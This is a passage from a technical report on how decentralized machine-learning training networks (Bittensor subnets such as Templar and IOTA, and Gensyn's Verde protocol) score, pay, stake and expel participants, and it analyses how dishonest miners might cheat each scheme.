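The collateral also shrinks as the miner earns. In one of Bittensor's examples, a miner locks 8 alpha and earns 0.5 per pay period, so all 8 are unlocked after 16 periods, or about 19 hours. If the miner starts cheating after that, it has no collateral left to lose. A miner can set a minimum that stays locked, and validators can refuse to score miners without one, but the chain does not require it.

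Bittensor's main worked example is a miner that games the rewards on a subnet that pays for trading signals. Its strategy looks excellent for months and then collapses. Validators stop scoring the miner, but by then it has collected emissions worth 80 TAO. If it paid a fee of 10 TAO, all of it burned, it makes a profit of 70 TAO and can start again under a new name. As a remedy, Bittensor proposes locking 90% of the same fee and releasing it at a rate of 0.2.

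The documentation gives the miner's profit as

profit = E + min(u × E, λ × T) − T,

where E is the emissions collected before validators stop scoring it, T the fee, λ the locked share and u the release rate. With E = 80, T = 10, λ = 0.9 and u = 0.2, the release is the smaller of 16 and 9, so the miner recovers all of its collateral and makes 79. At the same fee, the remedy therefore leaves the reward gamer 9 TAO *better* off than before.

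Collateral helps only if the owner also raises the fee. The table compares four arrangements, ignoring changes in the price of alpha.

| Fee (TAO) | Locked share | Reward gamer's profit | Honest miner's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 70 | 10 |
| 10 | 90% | 79 | 1 |
| 80 | none | 0 | 80 |
| 96 | 90% | 0 | 9.6 |

Either fee in the last two rows removes the reward gamer's profit, but with collateral an honest miner who stays long enough permanently loses 9.6 TAO instead of 80. The miner still needs 96 TAO at the start, and at a release rate of 0.2 it must earn 432 TAO to get the whole deposit back.

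The feature is off unless an owner turns it on, and changes apply only to later registrations. Bittensor's updated mining guide still states that the whole fee is burned on most subnets.

### Subnets with their own deposits

Some subnets had already built their own deposit systems, using contracts that run on the chain. On Lium, where miners rent out graphics cards, a miner deposits TAO for each machine. The only offense Lium's guide defines is taking a machine or its rental container offline while a customer is using it. The subnet's owner can then destroy the whole deposit for that machine. The guide gives the minimum deposit as seven days' rent in one passage and 24 hours' rent in another. To withdraw a deposit, the miner files a request and waits through a review period, during which the owner can refuse if a customer is still renting the machine.

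Bittensor's collateral guide describes a version of Lium's policy that uses the chain's new collateral. In that version, validators freeze a miner's deposit by withholding scores, and nobody can destroy it.

ComputeHorde, a subnet whose miners run computing jobs, comes closer to punishing false work. According to the README for its validator software, a validator can set up a collateral contract, and the software then prefers miners who have deposited collateral. The contract allows slashing for incorrect results on "organic" jobs, which come from customers and are not tests. The feature is optional, so a miner's exposure depends on which validators use it.

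Some of the offenses these deposits cover are easier to prove than others. A customer notices at once when a rented machine disappears, so detection is almost certain and a deposit of a week's rent may be enough. Wrong results are harder to spot. An archived version of Lium's contract was written for use on any subnet, and its documentation suggests automatically checking 1–2% of a miner's submissions. If a check catches cheating 90% of the time, those rates would require a stake of 268 to 546 in the running example, or 27 to 55 days' pay.

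Both subnets sell computing rather than train one shared model. A customer's job has a definite result that someone can reproduce by running the job again. Templar instead scored each miner by how much its work improved the shared model.

### How Gauntlet scores a miner

In Gauntlet, Templar's scoring system, every peer publishes a compressed summary of its proposed weight changes at the end of each training round. Lidin and colleagues call this a pseudo-gradient. Validators score the pseudo-gradients, and the peers apply an average of the best ones to their copies of the model.

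The validator first runs checks that take little compute on a large group of peers. A peer must publish its update within a short time window and in the right format. It must also send two numbers from each block of its weights, so that the validator can test whether the peer's copy of the model is up to date. Each training step moves every weight up or down by exactly the learning rate α, so the average difference between the peer's numbers and the validator's, divided by α, roughly measures how many steps apart the two copies are. A gap of more than three steps counts as a failure. Each failed check multiplies μ, one part of the peer's score, by 0.75, so eight failures in a row reduce μ to about a tenth of its value.

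The more expensive test covers only a few randomly chosen peers per round. The validator measures the model's loss on a random sample of text, applies a scaled-down version of one peer's update, and measures the loss again:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D),

where θ stands for the current weights, D for the text, Δ for the peer's update and β for a step size smaller than the learning rate. If the loss falls from 3.000 to 2.998, the peer scores 0.002. An update that makes the model worse gets a negative score.

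A peer doing the same thing can get very different scores from one round to the next, partly because the model keeps changing. Lidin and colleagues found that the ranking of peers within a round was much more reliable. Gauntlet therefore treats each round as a match between the peers it tested and feeds their ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. Each peer's rating rises or falls depending on which peers it beat, so peers that never appear in the same round can still be compared.

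A peer could earn a good rating by copying someone else's update, because all updates are public. So Gauntlet gives each peer its own text to train on in each round. An update should improve the model more on the text that produced it than on other text. The validator records +1 if the update helps more on the assigned text than on other text, and −1 if it helps less. The running average of these results is μ. Peers who train on their assigned text should have a positive μ over time, while a copier's should stay near zero.

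A peer's score is its OpenSkill rating multiplied by μ. To convert scores into pay, the validator subtracts the lowest score from each one, squares the results, and divides each square by the sum of the squares. If three peers score 2, 6 and 10, the differences are 0, 4 and 8, the squares are 0, 16 and 64, and the peers receive 0%, 20% and 80% of the pay. The squaring discourages Sybil identities because someone who splits ten graphics cards among ten weak accounts earns much less than someone who uses all ten for one strong account, provided that more computing produces a higher score. The validator posts the shares on the chain, where Yuma Consensus combines them with those of other validators.

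Gauntlet pays for useful updates without testing whether a peer followed instructions exactly, and peers may process extra data or tune their settings. Small differences between graphics cards, which can make an honest peer fail an exact recomputation, therefore do little harm. But the system depends on one trusted party more than its design suggests, because the validator with the most stake supplies both the reference copy of the model and the list of updates to apply.

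### The runs with 1.2 and 72 billion parameters

Lidin and colleagues first used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds, in a run that anyone could join. Each round, the peers applied the updates of the 15 highest-scoring peers with equal weight, and a validator ran the loss test on five peers. With at least 15 active peers, each could expect to be tested in at most a third of the rounds.

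The model performed about as well as one trained conventionally with a similar amount of computing, and both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Its loss fell faster than the conventional model's in the first half of the run, which suggests that the pay led some peers to process extra data or improve their settings.

In separate simulations, a peer that processed twice as much text earned a clearly higher rating, and the rating of one that lagged three rounds behind soon dropped. Neither peer was attacking the run. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may miss some malicious behavior, and that a single bad update can do damage before the peer's score falls. For example, one update with enormous values could dominate an average. To defend against this, they rescaled all updates to the same overall size before averaging them.

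*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run on the same subnet, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. At least 70 participants contributed. On average, 24.4 were active in each round and 16.9 had their updates included, out of a maximum of 20. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips, so these were not home users. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an older model trained in a data center on nearly twice as many tokens.

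Validators dealt with bad updates mainly by excluding submissions that looked copied or poor. They kept slightly more peers active than the run needed so that another could replace any that dropped out. They also scaled updates relative to the median size so that no participant could dominate a round. The gap of 7.5 between active and included peers doesn't measure how many were cheating, because the limit of 20 also excluded sound work.

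Both runs took place before Bittensor introduced miner collateral, so the protocol itself put no deposit from these miners at risk. A miner caught cheating lost its pay, its rating and the fee it had paid for its place. The large run's success on those terms is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about deterrence, because nobody knows how many participants tried to cheat or would have under weaker checks. Covenant AI, the company behind the large run, has since left Bittensor abruptly, according to *veAlpha Governance Layer* (Teixeira, 2025), a draft proposal updated in April 2026.

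### Why the loss test fails for a single stage

Bittensor's fees, evictions and emissions work with any scoring method, and a pipeline network could adopt Gauntlet's checks on timing, format and synchronization with few changes. The loss test would be harder to adopt because a validator has to run text through every layer to measure the loss, so it needs the whole model. A network could solve this by paying for a few well-equipped validators.

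A stage peer's update is harder to judge because it also depends on other peers' work. Suppose the peer at stage 4 updates its own layers correctly but sends random numbers to stage 3 in place of activation gradients. The updates from stages 1 to 3 would then be based on those random numbers. A validator that tests each stage's update separately would find that only stage 4's helps, so it would pay the dishonest peer and penalize three honest ones.

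False activations put even more peers under suspicion, because they spoil the gradients of all seven on the route. All seven updates may fail the test, in which case the validator knows that something went wrong on that route but not which peer caused it.

Gauntlet's defense against copying also depends on each peer training on text that the validator chose for it. In a pipeline, a validator could record which batches each peer processed, but all seven peers on a route process the same batch, so the comparison would not show which of them had skipped its share.

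Gauntlet also needs a common reference. In an earlier version, Lidin and colleagues let the peers' and validators' copies of the model drift apart somewhat, and then struggled to tell whether a poor result came from a bad update or from a difference between the copies. In a pipeline, peers that share a stage hold copies of it that drift apart between averaging rounds, and each peer's update fits only the version of the other six stages that it trained with.

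On Templar, a validator can remove a bad update completely by giving it a weight of zero, because the model's new weights are the old ones minus a weighted sum of the peers' updates. In pipeline-parallel training, even a perfect test of updates would come too late to protect the run in this way. Other peers use a cheat's activations within moments, long before any validator scores an update, and leaving out the cheat's update does not repair the updates that others computed from those activations. IOTA's miners each hold one stage, so it has to score them in another way.

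## How does IOTA score, pay and expel peers that hold one stage?

Macrocosmos, the company that runs IOTA on Bittensor's subnet 9, has described two ways of judging a miner that holds only one stage. In the 2025 design, validators secretly repeated a miner's work and compared the results. Under the rules it published in 2026, validators check the activations that miners send forward for signs of faking. Neither description includes a stake that a miner could forfeit.

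### The orchestrator, the miners and the validators

A central server called the orchestrator directs the training. Quinque and colleagues chose this design over a fully peer-to-peer network so that one party could see every interaction, audit it and enforce the incentives. The orchestrator assigns each new miner a stage, counts the batches that miner completes and announces when miners should average their weights. Between them, the miners hold every stage, including the first and the last, and validators score the miners.

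In the 2025 design, miners upload their activations to shared storage, where miners at the next stage collect them. Once enough miners have finished a minimum number of batches, the orchestrator asks them for their weights. For example, if the minimum is 50 and three miners at a stage have completed 80, 60 and 30 batches, the first two upload their weights and the orchestrator ignores the third miner's batches. This keeps a slow machine from delaying the run.

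Miners share heavily compressed weights frequently and, less often, their full weights and optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight). A new miner waits for the next full synchronization, copies the state of the other miners at its stage and starts work. Quinque and colleagues call the time between two full synchronizations an epoch.

### Secret re-runs in the 2025 design

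To repeat a stage peer's work, a validator needs the peer's inputs and weights. IOTA's validators copied a randomly chosen miner's weights and optimizer state at a full synchronization and could read the activations from shared storage.

The validator then ran the miner's layers forward and backward on the same inputs for an epoch. It compared its results with the miner's by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. According to Macrocosmos' June 2025 guide *Subnet 9 Validating*, the validator also repeated the averaging step and compared the resulting weights and optimizer state with those the miner had uploaded. The miner did not know when a validator was shadowing it.

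Cosine similarity ignores scale, so a miner that multiplied every activation by ten would still score a perfect 1. A miner that added an error a tenth the size of the true output, in an unrelated direction, would score 1/√(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.995. The threshold therefore needs to be high, but not so high that an honest miner fails because its graphics card rounds differently.

A miner that passed earned a score equal to the number of activations it had processed in that epoch. Quinque and colleagues count backward passes instead, which gives the same count for batches that complete both the forward and backward passes. The score counted in full for a fixed period and then dropped to zero.

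This rule deters free riders better than an ordinary audit does, because work that nobody checks earns nothing. In the earlier model, a cheat collected full pay for every unaudited period, so rare audits required a large stake. Here a miner's whole income comes from the epochs that validators repeat. If an audit catches bad work with probability d, a miner that always cheats earns r(1 − d) on average, and honesty pays when

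d × r > c_h − c_l.

This condition does not depend on the audit rate. With the earlier figures (pay of 10, a saving of 5), honesty is more profitable than cheating if d is above one half. At d = 0.9, an honest miner makes a profit of 4 per day and a cheat makes none, even with no stake and no reputation.

Rare audits make an honest miner's pay erratic. Suppose a score counts for ten hours, an epoch lasts half an hour, and validators repeat 5% of each miner's epochs. A miner then has one score at a time on average, and 36% of the time it has none. In their simulations, Quinque and colleagues found that if scores counted for less than ten hours, keeping pay steady would probably require several full synchronizations an hour. Counting scores for longer would steady pay, but it would also slow feedback and keep bad miners in the network longer.

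The checks also took a lot of computing. Repeating one miner's epoch took up to an hour, so a validator could check only about 24 miners a day. Each check also finished too late to stop false activations from spreading.

In *Orion-100B* (2026), Cruz, Macrocosmos' chief technology officer, writes that IOTA's first public test launched in June 2025, open to anyone, with a target model of 15 billion parameters in five stages. The run collapsed almost immediately from a combination of overload and adversarial attacks. Cruz does not separate the two causes, so the collapse shows that people attacked the run but not how well the re-runs caught them.

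Validators also pooled their scores through the orchestrator, so they all published the same weights. Macrocosmos presented this as a way to guarantee agreement among them. When all validators publish the same weights, Yuma Consensus has no outliers to cut, and a false score that one validator adds to the pool affects all of their weights.

### Scoring forward activations in 2026

According to Macrocosmos' *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*, as of August 2026, validators score each miner's forward activations. They check the activations for consistency over time, agreement with other miners at the same stage, and the "energy and structure" that real training produces. They also look for repetition and other signs of shortcuts. The exact thresholds can change from run to run. The rules no longer mention re-runs.

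These checks should need much less computing than a re-run, so validators can apply them continuously, and small differences between graphics cards matter less. However, unlike a re-run, they test only whether a miner's output is plausible, not whether it is correct.

A miner could exploit that gap by skipping part of its stage. Each layer in a transformer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, so a miner that ran three of its four layers would probably send activations that were fairly close to the right ones, about the right size, and smooth over time. The miner would save about a quarter of its computation. Whether the checks would catch it depends on how tight the thresholds are.

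Macrocosmos argues that a miner cannot do well by relying on one trick, because the checks measure several independent properties of its activations. This makes crude faking difficult, but every check uses the same activations, so one good imitation could pass them all.

The scoring also leaves out the backward pass, so a miner can send honest activations forward, return random numbers as activation gradients and still earn its full score. Backward passes typically take about twice as much computing as forward passes, so skipping them saves roughly two thirds of the work, or 4 of the 6 that honest work costs in the running example. The scoring checks would never detect this, so p is zero and no stake, however large, would make honest work more profitable than cheating. The 2025 design had closed this gap by repeating the backward passes and counting them toward pay.

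Other parts of the system might still expose such a miner. If it returned nothing, the miners before it would keep waiting, so it would have to send something. But the model's loss might not reveal it, since zeroed gradients barely raised the final loss in Dolatabadi and colleagues' experiment.

### From a score to a payment

Validators add up each miner's scores over roughly the last day. Macrocosmos can apply an individual multiplier to the total, and if the result is negative, it drops the miner from the calculation. The miner's weight on the chain is then

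weight = (S_m / ΣS) × (1 − b) × w × a,

where S_m is the miner's total score, ΣS the total for all miners in the run, b the share of the run's rewards that Macrocosmos burns, w the run's share of the subnet's emissions, and a the fraction of the day that the run was active.

For example, suppose 1,000 batches pass through each of seven stages and every forward pass earns one point, for a total of 7,000 points in the run. A miner that handled 200 batches has 2.9% of the total. If the run receives half of the subnet's emissions, burns 20% of its rewards and was active all day, the miner's weight is 200/7,000 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 1.1%.

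IOTA's formula makes a miner's pay proportional to its score, although the documentation also describes the top miners' rewards as disproportionately high. Someone who splits one machine's work among ten accounts therefore earns the same as with one account, minus the extra registration fees. Gauntlet squares scores, so splitting work this way reduces total pay.

Because the formula pays each miner a share of a fixed amount, a miner also gains slightly when others score badly. In a pipeline it has some power to lower their scores, since honest miners at later stages produce strange activations when they receive strange ones. Macrocosmos acknowledges a milder version of the problem in *TAH Support and FAQs*, a help page for Train at Home, its app for contributing a Mac to IOTA. It says that people with strong machines and fast connections sometimes perform poorly because of the participants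 the system has matched them with.

To guard against its own mistakes, Macrocosmos also caps the total share of emissions that miners can receive. If the runs together claim more than 100%, it pays no miners for that period. Any emissions that miners don't earn go to the subnet owner, a practice the documentation calls burning.

### Three ways to be expelled

A miner that Macrocosmos expels from its stage stops earning, and the network keeps a record of the removal. Macrocosmos describes three routes.

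- At the end of each epoch, a run can automatically expel miners on their scores. It can remove a fixed number of the lowest-scoring miners at each stage, or every miner at or below a set score. A run can also have a no-kick policy, under which even a poor score never leads to expulsion.
- An operator can remove a single miner at any time and record the reason.
- A ban on an operator removes all of that operator's miners at once and blocks their pending registrations.

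Automatically removing the lowest scorers expels someone every time, even if all the miners are honest. If a run had 12 epochs a day and expelled one miner per stage each epoch, it would lose 12 miners per stage every day. A cheat with several accounts could also protect its better ones by keeping a worse one at the bottom of the ranking. An automatic score threshold has neither problem, but somebody has to choose a level that separates slow miners from dishonest ones.

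The automatic policies exempt miners that are still downloading weights, and they skip any expulsion that would leave a stage with too few miners to function. Skipping these expulsions keeps training going, but if most miners at a stage are dishonest, the automatic policies may be unable to remove them, and an operator would have to step in.

IOTA does not treat crashes as misconduct. The orchestrator resets a miner that disconnects or falls out of step, and the miner rejoins the same stage. The first reset is immediate, and each later one takes longer, up to about five minutes.

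### What an expelled miner loses

The August 2026 rules do not mention slashing, a deposit or the miner collateral that Bittensor had introduced a month earlier.

The closest thing to a stake is the one-day scoring window, which delays part of a miner's pay. After a miner stops work, its scores drop out of the total gradually over the next day, during which it collects about half a day's pay for past work. A miner that Macrocosmos expels loses this pay, worth 5 in the running example. If it rejoins at once under another name, it loses about 5 more while it builds up a day's scores again.

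If rejoining also requires a new fee of 20, expulsion costs 25 in total, and the daily chance of expulsion for cheating must exceed 20% to outweigh a saving of 5. If the miner can rejoin without paying again, the chance would have to be close to 100%. Macrocosmos mentions blocked registrations only for bans on operators. In a run that never expels anyone for low scores, only the run's operator can expel a miner, and miners who cheat but keep high scores lose nothing.

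People who join through Train at Home have even less to lose. According to the help page as of November 2026, they need no account or crypto tokens and can leave at any time without penalty. Their rewards depend mainly on how many tokens they process and how often they return their weights, with adjustments for uptime and quality, according to Macrocosmos' *TAH User Guide*. Paying for returned weights gives them some reason to finish the backward pass, but they could return weights they had barely changed.

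Train at Home also has a collective penalty. About once a day, Macrocosmos checks whether the run's loss has reached a new low. If not, the company can freeze everyone's payouts for that period and may release them later. It describes this as an economic safeguard within its "layered validation stack".

The pay freeze gives a free rider only a weak reason to care whether the model improves. If a participant earns 10 a day and saves 5 by cheating, the freeze alone would deter it only if its cheating had more than a 50% chance of causing a freeze. That is unlikely in a run with 100 participants, and a freeze may only delay pay rather than cancel it. Honest participants lose just as much in a freeze, including when the model's loss rises for ordinary reasons or a machine at another stage fails to deliver its results. A saboteur who pushed the loss up slightly could hold up everyone's pay.

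### Two miners merge every shard

A dishonest miner could also falsify the averaging that keeps the copies of a stage alike. IOTA guards against this by having two miners compute each part of the average. Quinque and colleagues call their version of this averaging Butterfly All-Reduce.

A stage with N miners has N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs. Each miner divides its weights into that many pieces, called shards, and the orchestrator randomly assigns each shard to one pair. Both members download every miner's copy of the shard, average the copies and upload the result. If the two results differ, at least one member made a mistake or cheated.

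Five miners form ten pairs, and each pair merges one of ten shards. Each miner therefore merges four shards, one with each of the other miners. This duplication requires about 38% more traffic than giving each shard to a single miner, but it provides a check on each miner's merging from every other miner at its stage.

A chart of all the disagreements can then identify the cheats. In an example with 50 miners, of whom ten are deceptive, a miner that falsifies everything disagrees with all 40 honest miners, while an honest miner disagrees with only ten. The method also tolerates miners that simply drop out, because a shard survives as long as one member of its pair does. If k miners fail, the surviving share is

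1 − k(k − 1)/(N(N − 1)).

The formula that Quinque and colleagues print gives the share of weights lost instead of the share that survives. For ten failures among 50 miners, it gives 3.7%, when the correct figure is 96.3%. The corrected formula agrees with their statement that more than 99% of the weights survive a failure rate of 10%.

If both miners in a pair are colluding, they can upload the same false average and no mismatch appears. Ten colluders among 50 miners form 45 of the 1,225 possible pairs, or about 3.7%. Ten colluders would form a much larger share of the pairs at a small stage.

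| Miners at the stage | Colluders | Shards that colluders control |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 3 | 30% |
| 50 | 10 | 3.7% |
| 50 | 25 | 24% |

Miners can collude by comparing their assignments, although Quinque and colleagues argue that the procedure prevents collusion because each miner knows only its own. Any two miners share exactly one shard, so colluders can compare lists to find the shards they have in common. If they falsify only those shards and merge all the others honestly, they never disagree with an honest miner and do not show up on the chart. The number of shards they share limits how much they can falsify this way.

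At the smallest stages, the chart can make an honest miner look dishonest. If two of three miners collude, backing each other and contradicting the honest one, the honest miner disagrees with both of the others, while each colluder disagrees with only one.

The check also covers only the averaging. A miner that trains badly, or deliberately changes its weights before uploading them, still passes if it then averages the uploads correctly. The 2025 re-runs could catch this because validators compared a miner's weights with their own. Quinque and colleagues note that the pairs could reduce the damage from extreme weights by using an average that limits the influence of outliers.

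### Blame by average loss

IOTA's designers also proposed a way to find out which miner on a route had spoiled a batch, the problem that makes Gauntlet's loss test unsuitable for a pipeline. They call it CLASP, short for Contribution Loss Assessment via Sampling of Pathways. The orchestrator sends each text sample along a random route with one miner per stage and records the route and the final loss. After many samples, a validator computes for each miner the average loss of all the samples that passed through it:

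average loss of miner i = (sum of the losses on routes through i) / (number of those routes).

A bad batch counts against every miner on its route. Honest miners share most of their other routes with honest peers, so bad batches count against them less often than against the cheat, which is on the route every time its cheating raises the loss.

Quinque and colleagues tested this in a toy simulation with five stages of five miners each, without training a model. The loss of each sample varied randomly around a mean of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a malicious miner on the route raised both the mean and the standard deviation by 10%. The malicious miners stood out clearly from the honest ones.

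A case with one malicious miner shows why. Routes through it have an average loss of 4.95. The other four miners at its stage average 4.50, because their routes cannot include it. Miners at the other four stages average 4.59, since a fifth of their routes pass through it. The honest miners at its stage therefore look better than everyone else. Quinque and colleagues also observed this side effect, which makes the malicious miner easier to spot.

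Harm of 10% is easy to detect, and Quinque and colleagues expect the harm in real training to be greater. A careful cheat would do less. If a miner corrupts one batch in a hundred and raises the loss of that batch by 10%, its average loss rises by only 0.1%, or 0.0045. The random error in an average of n samples is 0.2/√n. For the difference to equal three times this error, a common threshold for an outlier, n must be

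(3 × 0.2 / 0.0045)² ≈ 18,000.

Even with 18,000 samples, the cheat would cross the threshold only about half the time. Detecting it 98% of the time takes about 49,000 samples.

With five miners per stage, each miner sees a fifth of the samples, so the run must process about 90,000 samples for each miner to get 18,000. If a sample has 4,000 tokens and the network trains on 9,000 tokens per second, the speed that Cruz reports for IOTA's largest run, this takes about 11 hours. That is fast enough to affect pay based on the last day's work. But harm ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many samples, or about 46 days, and no number of samples will reveal a cheat that leaves the loss on ordinary text unchanged.

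A threshold of three standard errors can also flag honest miners. If 35 honest miners each face a fresh test every day for 40 days, the chance that at least one crosses the threshold by luck is about 85%. Requiring a repeat result before expelling anyone would reduce the risk, but it would also delay the expulsion of dishonest miners.

CLASP also assumes that the reported losses are accurate and that miners at different stages do not cooperate. Miners at the last stage compute the losses, so one of them could report false values to hide an accomplice or frame a rival. Quinque and colleagues suggest spot checks, or having those miners submit their top predictions so that validators can recompute the loss.

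The simple average also needs random routes. If the routing favors certain connections and an honest miner receives 60% of its batches from a cheat instead of 20%, the honest miner's average loss rises from 4.59 to 4.77, and it begins to look like a cheat itself. A statistical model that estimated the effects of all the miners together could correct for this if the routes varied enough.

There is no good evidence that CLASP has ever determined miners' pay. It was not in IOTA's first release, and Macrocosmos wrote in June 2025 that it would add it soon. A year later, *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model*, an article in the Bittensor trade publication The TAO Daily, described CLASP as the method that determines pay, but it was probably repeating the 2025 design. Macrocosmos' rules from August 2026 set pay by checks on activations and don't mention CLASP or the loss on a miner's routes.

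### Whose machines train the models?

IOTA's largest run did not test any of these incentives, because it did not include strangers who might profit from faking the work. In 2026, Macrocosmos trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.1 billion tokens for about two days, stopping because of the cost. The model had 16 stages with three copies of each. Cruz reports that each of the 48 machines was a single A100 graphics card, and that Macrocosmos had obtained them from several providers across five data centers in the United States. The copies of each stage stayed closely in step throughout, which is good evidence for the engineering. Cruz lists open participation by untrusted machines as a later step.

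Macrocosmos still buys computing for some runs. Its *Auditor Payout System*, as it stood in November 2026, describes a public record of why the company chose or dropped each graphics card for a run, with the card's price and the rejected alternatives. Despite the name, it audits the company's purchases, not miners' honesty. The purchasing system uses a simple kind of reputation by avoiding types of machine that have recently failed at a given location. This rewards reliability, but a machine that returned false numbers on time would keep its good record.

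The business is moving in the same direction. Macrocosmos' *The Case for Liquid Training* (2026) proposes training models on graphics cards while their owners are not using them. The company planned to start with pilot customers in the second half of the year. Macrocosmos' *The home of liquid training*, IOTA's product page in November 2026, offers the system to companies that train models or run computing platforms, and does not mention miners. A network of known suppliers could use contracts to deter cheating, but a network of anonymous miners cannot.

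Strangers still take part through Train at Home, which has been open to everyone in 2026. Cruz calls it a fully functioning training swarm, but also a demonstration that isn't yet ready for a model with 100 billion parameters. According to The TAO Daily's *Training at Home Launch*, the system checks that each device runs the correct software and that its work is valid. If the software check is reliable, it would stop ordinary users from faking work with a modified program, even when the scoring rules would miss the fake.

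The open runs are smaller. The TAO Daily reported that a run of a three-billion-parameter model began on June 3, 2026, with seven stages and 128 machines. A Bittensor figure known as Const set it up in about five minutes for around 5 TAO. The article describes the machines as belonging to 128 different people, but there may be fewer, because Train at Home lets one person run several devices and collect all the rewards at a single address.

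## How would Gensyn's disputes and stakes catch a dishonest worker?

Gensyn, a company that set out to build an open market for machine-learning computation, has two providers run the same job with software that gives identical results down to the last bit. Any difference between their results means that at least one of them did not follow instructions. This check is stricter than the one IOTA's validators used in 2025, when they repeated a miner's work and had to tolerate small differences in results between graphics cards.

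Gensyn has built software that identifies who was at fault in a dispute, and the software's documented uses are mostly checks on the outputs of trained models. The plan to punish dishonest workers by taking their stakes dates from a 2022 design. There seems to be no public record of Gensyn taking anyone's stake over false training work.

### Two providers and a referee

The method is called refereed delegation, after a 2013 paper by the cryptographers Canetti, Riva and Rothblum. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to machine learning for Gensyn.

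A client gives one job to two or more providers. If they return the same result, the client accepts it. If the results differ, a referee has to decide who is right without redoing the job, because a client that could redo the job would not need the providers. The referee looks for the first point where the two computations differ. Both providers agree on everything before it, so the referee only has to check one small operation.

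Truebit's disputes follow the same logic for ordinary programs. Neural networks are harder because the state of the computation takes up many gigabytes and each step runs highly parallel code. Providers therefore exchange hashes instead of the data. A hash is a short fingerprint, 32 bytes long in the common SHA-256 scheme, that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. A provider that has sent the hash of its weights cannot later pass off different weights as the originals.

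### Finding one operation among 32 million

Suppose two providers disagree about the final weights of a training job. The job has 8,000 training steps of 4,000 operations each, or 32 million operations in total. These operations include the matrix multiplications and additions in the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update.

The protocol, Verde, first finds the training step where the two providers began to disagree. While training, each provider saves a checkpoint every 400 steps, 20 in all, and sends the referee their hashes when the dispute begins. For example, the hashes might match at step 4,800 and differ at step 5,200. Both providers then rerun those 400 steps from the checkpoint they share, saving every 20 steps. The hashes now match at step 5,060 and differ at step 5,080. The providers rerun those 20 steps and hash every one, which shows that they first disagreed at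 step 5,067. The referee has compared at most 60 pairs of hashes, and each provider has rerun 420 steps, or about 5% of the job.

Verde then looks for the first operation in that step on which the providers disagree. Each provider lists the step's 4,000 operations in a fixed order and, for each one, hashes a record of its type, its connections to other operations, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee compares the two lists of hashes in order until it reaches the first mismatch. Each list is only 128 kilobytes.

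A provider cannot invent a new list for the dispute, because the checkpoint hash it sent earlier is the top of a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes built from exactly these records. If the list does not reproduce that hash, the referee knows the provider has changed the records.

Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes a version that uses binary search at both levels. It tests the midpoint and discards the half that cannot contain the first disagreement. In the example, it takes about 13 comparisons to find the step and 12 to find the operation, or 25 in total for 32 million operations.

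Binary search over every step requires a commitment for every step, which the 2025 protocol avoided because of the time and storage needed. Arun and colleagues took about 2.5 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of a model with a billion parameters, and 15 seconds for one with eight billion. At 15 seconds each, 8,000 checkpoints would take 33 hours to hash one after another. Saving fewer checkpoints means rerunning more of the job in a dispute. For the larger model, 20 checkpoints at each level take a few hundred gigabytes and limit the rerun to under 6% of the job. Using 100 checkpoints reduces the rerun to about 1% but takes a few terabytes.

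What the referee does next depends on how the two records differ.

- If they show different operations or connections, the referee compares them with the model that the client specified.
- If they show different inputs, the referee asks where the input came from. For a weight from the starting checkpoint, only an honest provider can produce a short proof that the value belongs there. For the output of an earlier operation, the referee opens that operation's record, on which both providers agree.
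- If the inputs match and the outputs differ, the referee runs the operation itself.

Only the last case requires any real computing, and not much of it. The largest operation in most language models, a matrix multiplication, splits into pieces that each need a few dozen megabytes of memory. According to Arun and colleagues, this takes two orders of magnitude less computing than rerunning a whole step.

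### Why honest machines must agree to the last bit

Comparing hashes shows whether two results differ, but not by how much. If two honest graphics cards disagreed in the seventh digit, their hashes would differ as much as those of an honest provider and a cheat. The referee would then rule against an honest provider.

Different cards do disagree in this way, because computers round after every addition and the order of the additions can therefore change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 still gives 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101. Graphics cards split long sums among many processors, and cards with different numbers of processors add the pieces in different orders.

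Gensyn's RepOps library makes operators reproducible by fixing the order of additions. In a matrix multiplication, each number in the result is the sum of many products. RepOps lets a card compute these numbers in any order, or at the same time, but always adds the products for each number in the same sequence. It also replaces functions such as the exponential, which different cards compute slightly differently.

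Forcing a fixed order leaves some of the card idle. The benchmarks in *Verde* (2025) compare RepOps with the standard software on the same cards:

| Model | Card | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
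| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

The overhead was around 200% for matrices 256 numbers wide, but settled at 60–70% on an RTX 3090, a consumer card, as the matrices grew. Larger models therefore have relatively low overhead, provided that the card has enough memory.

These figures probably understate the overhead for a training network, because both sides of the comparison used 32-bit numbers, the only format RepOps supported at the time. Most training uses shorter formats that save memory and time.

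With two providers, training uses about 3.3 times the computing of a single ordinary run at the best figure in the table, and about 9.5 times at the worst. That is a lot of extra computing, but a cryptographic proof that the work was correct takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the work itself.

Software updates can also make honest providers' results differ. According to Gensyn's documentation as of November 2026, results from earlier releases of its reproducible software may not match those from the current version, 0.8.0, because changes to the operators altered the last bits. A network that took deposits over any mismatch would have to make every provider run the same release, or an honest provider that updated a day late could lose its stake.

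### The need for one honest provider

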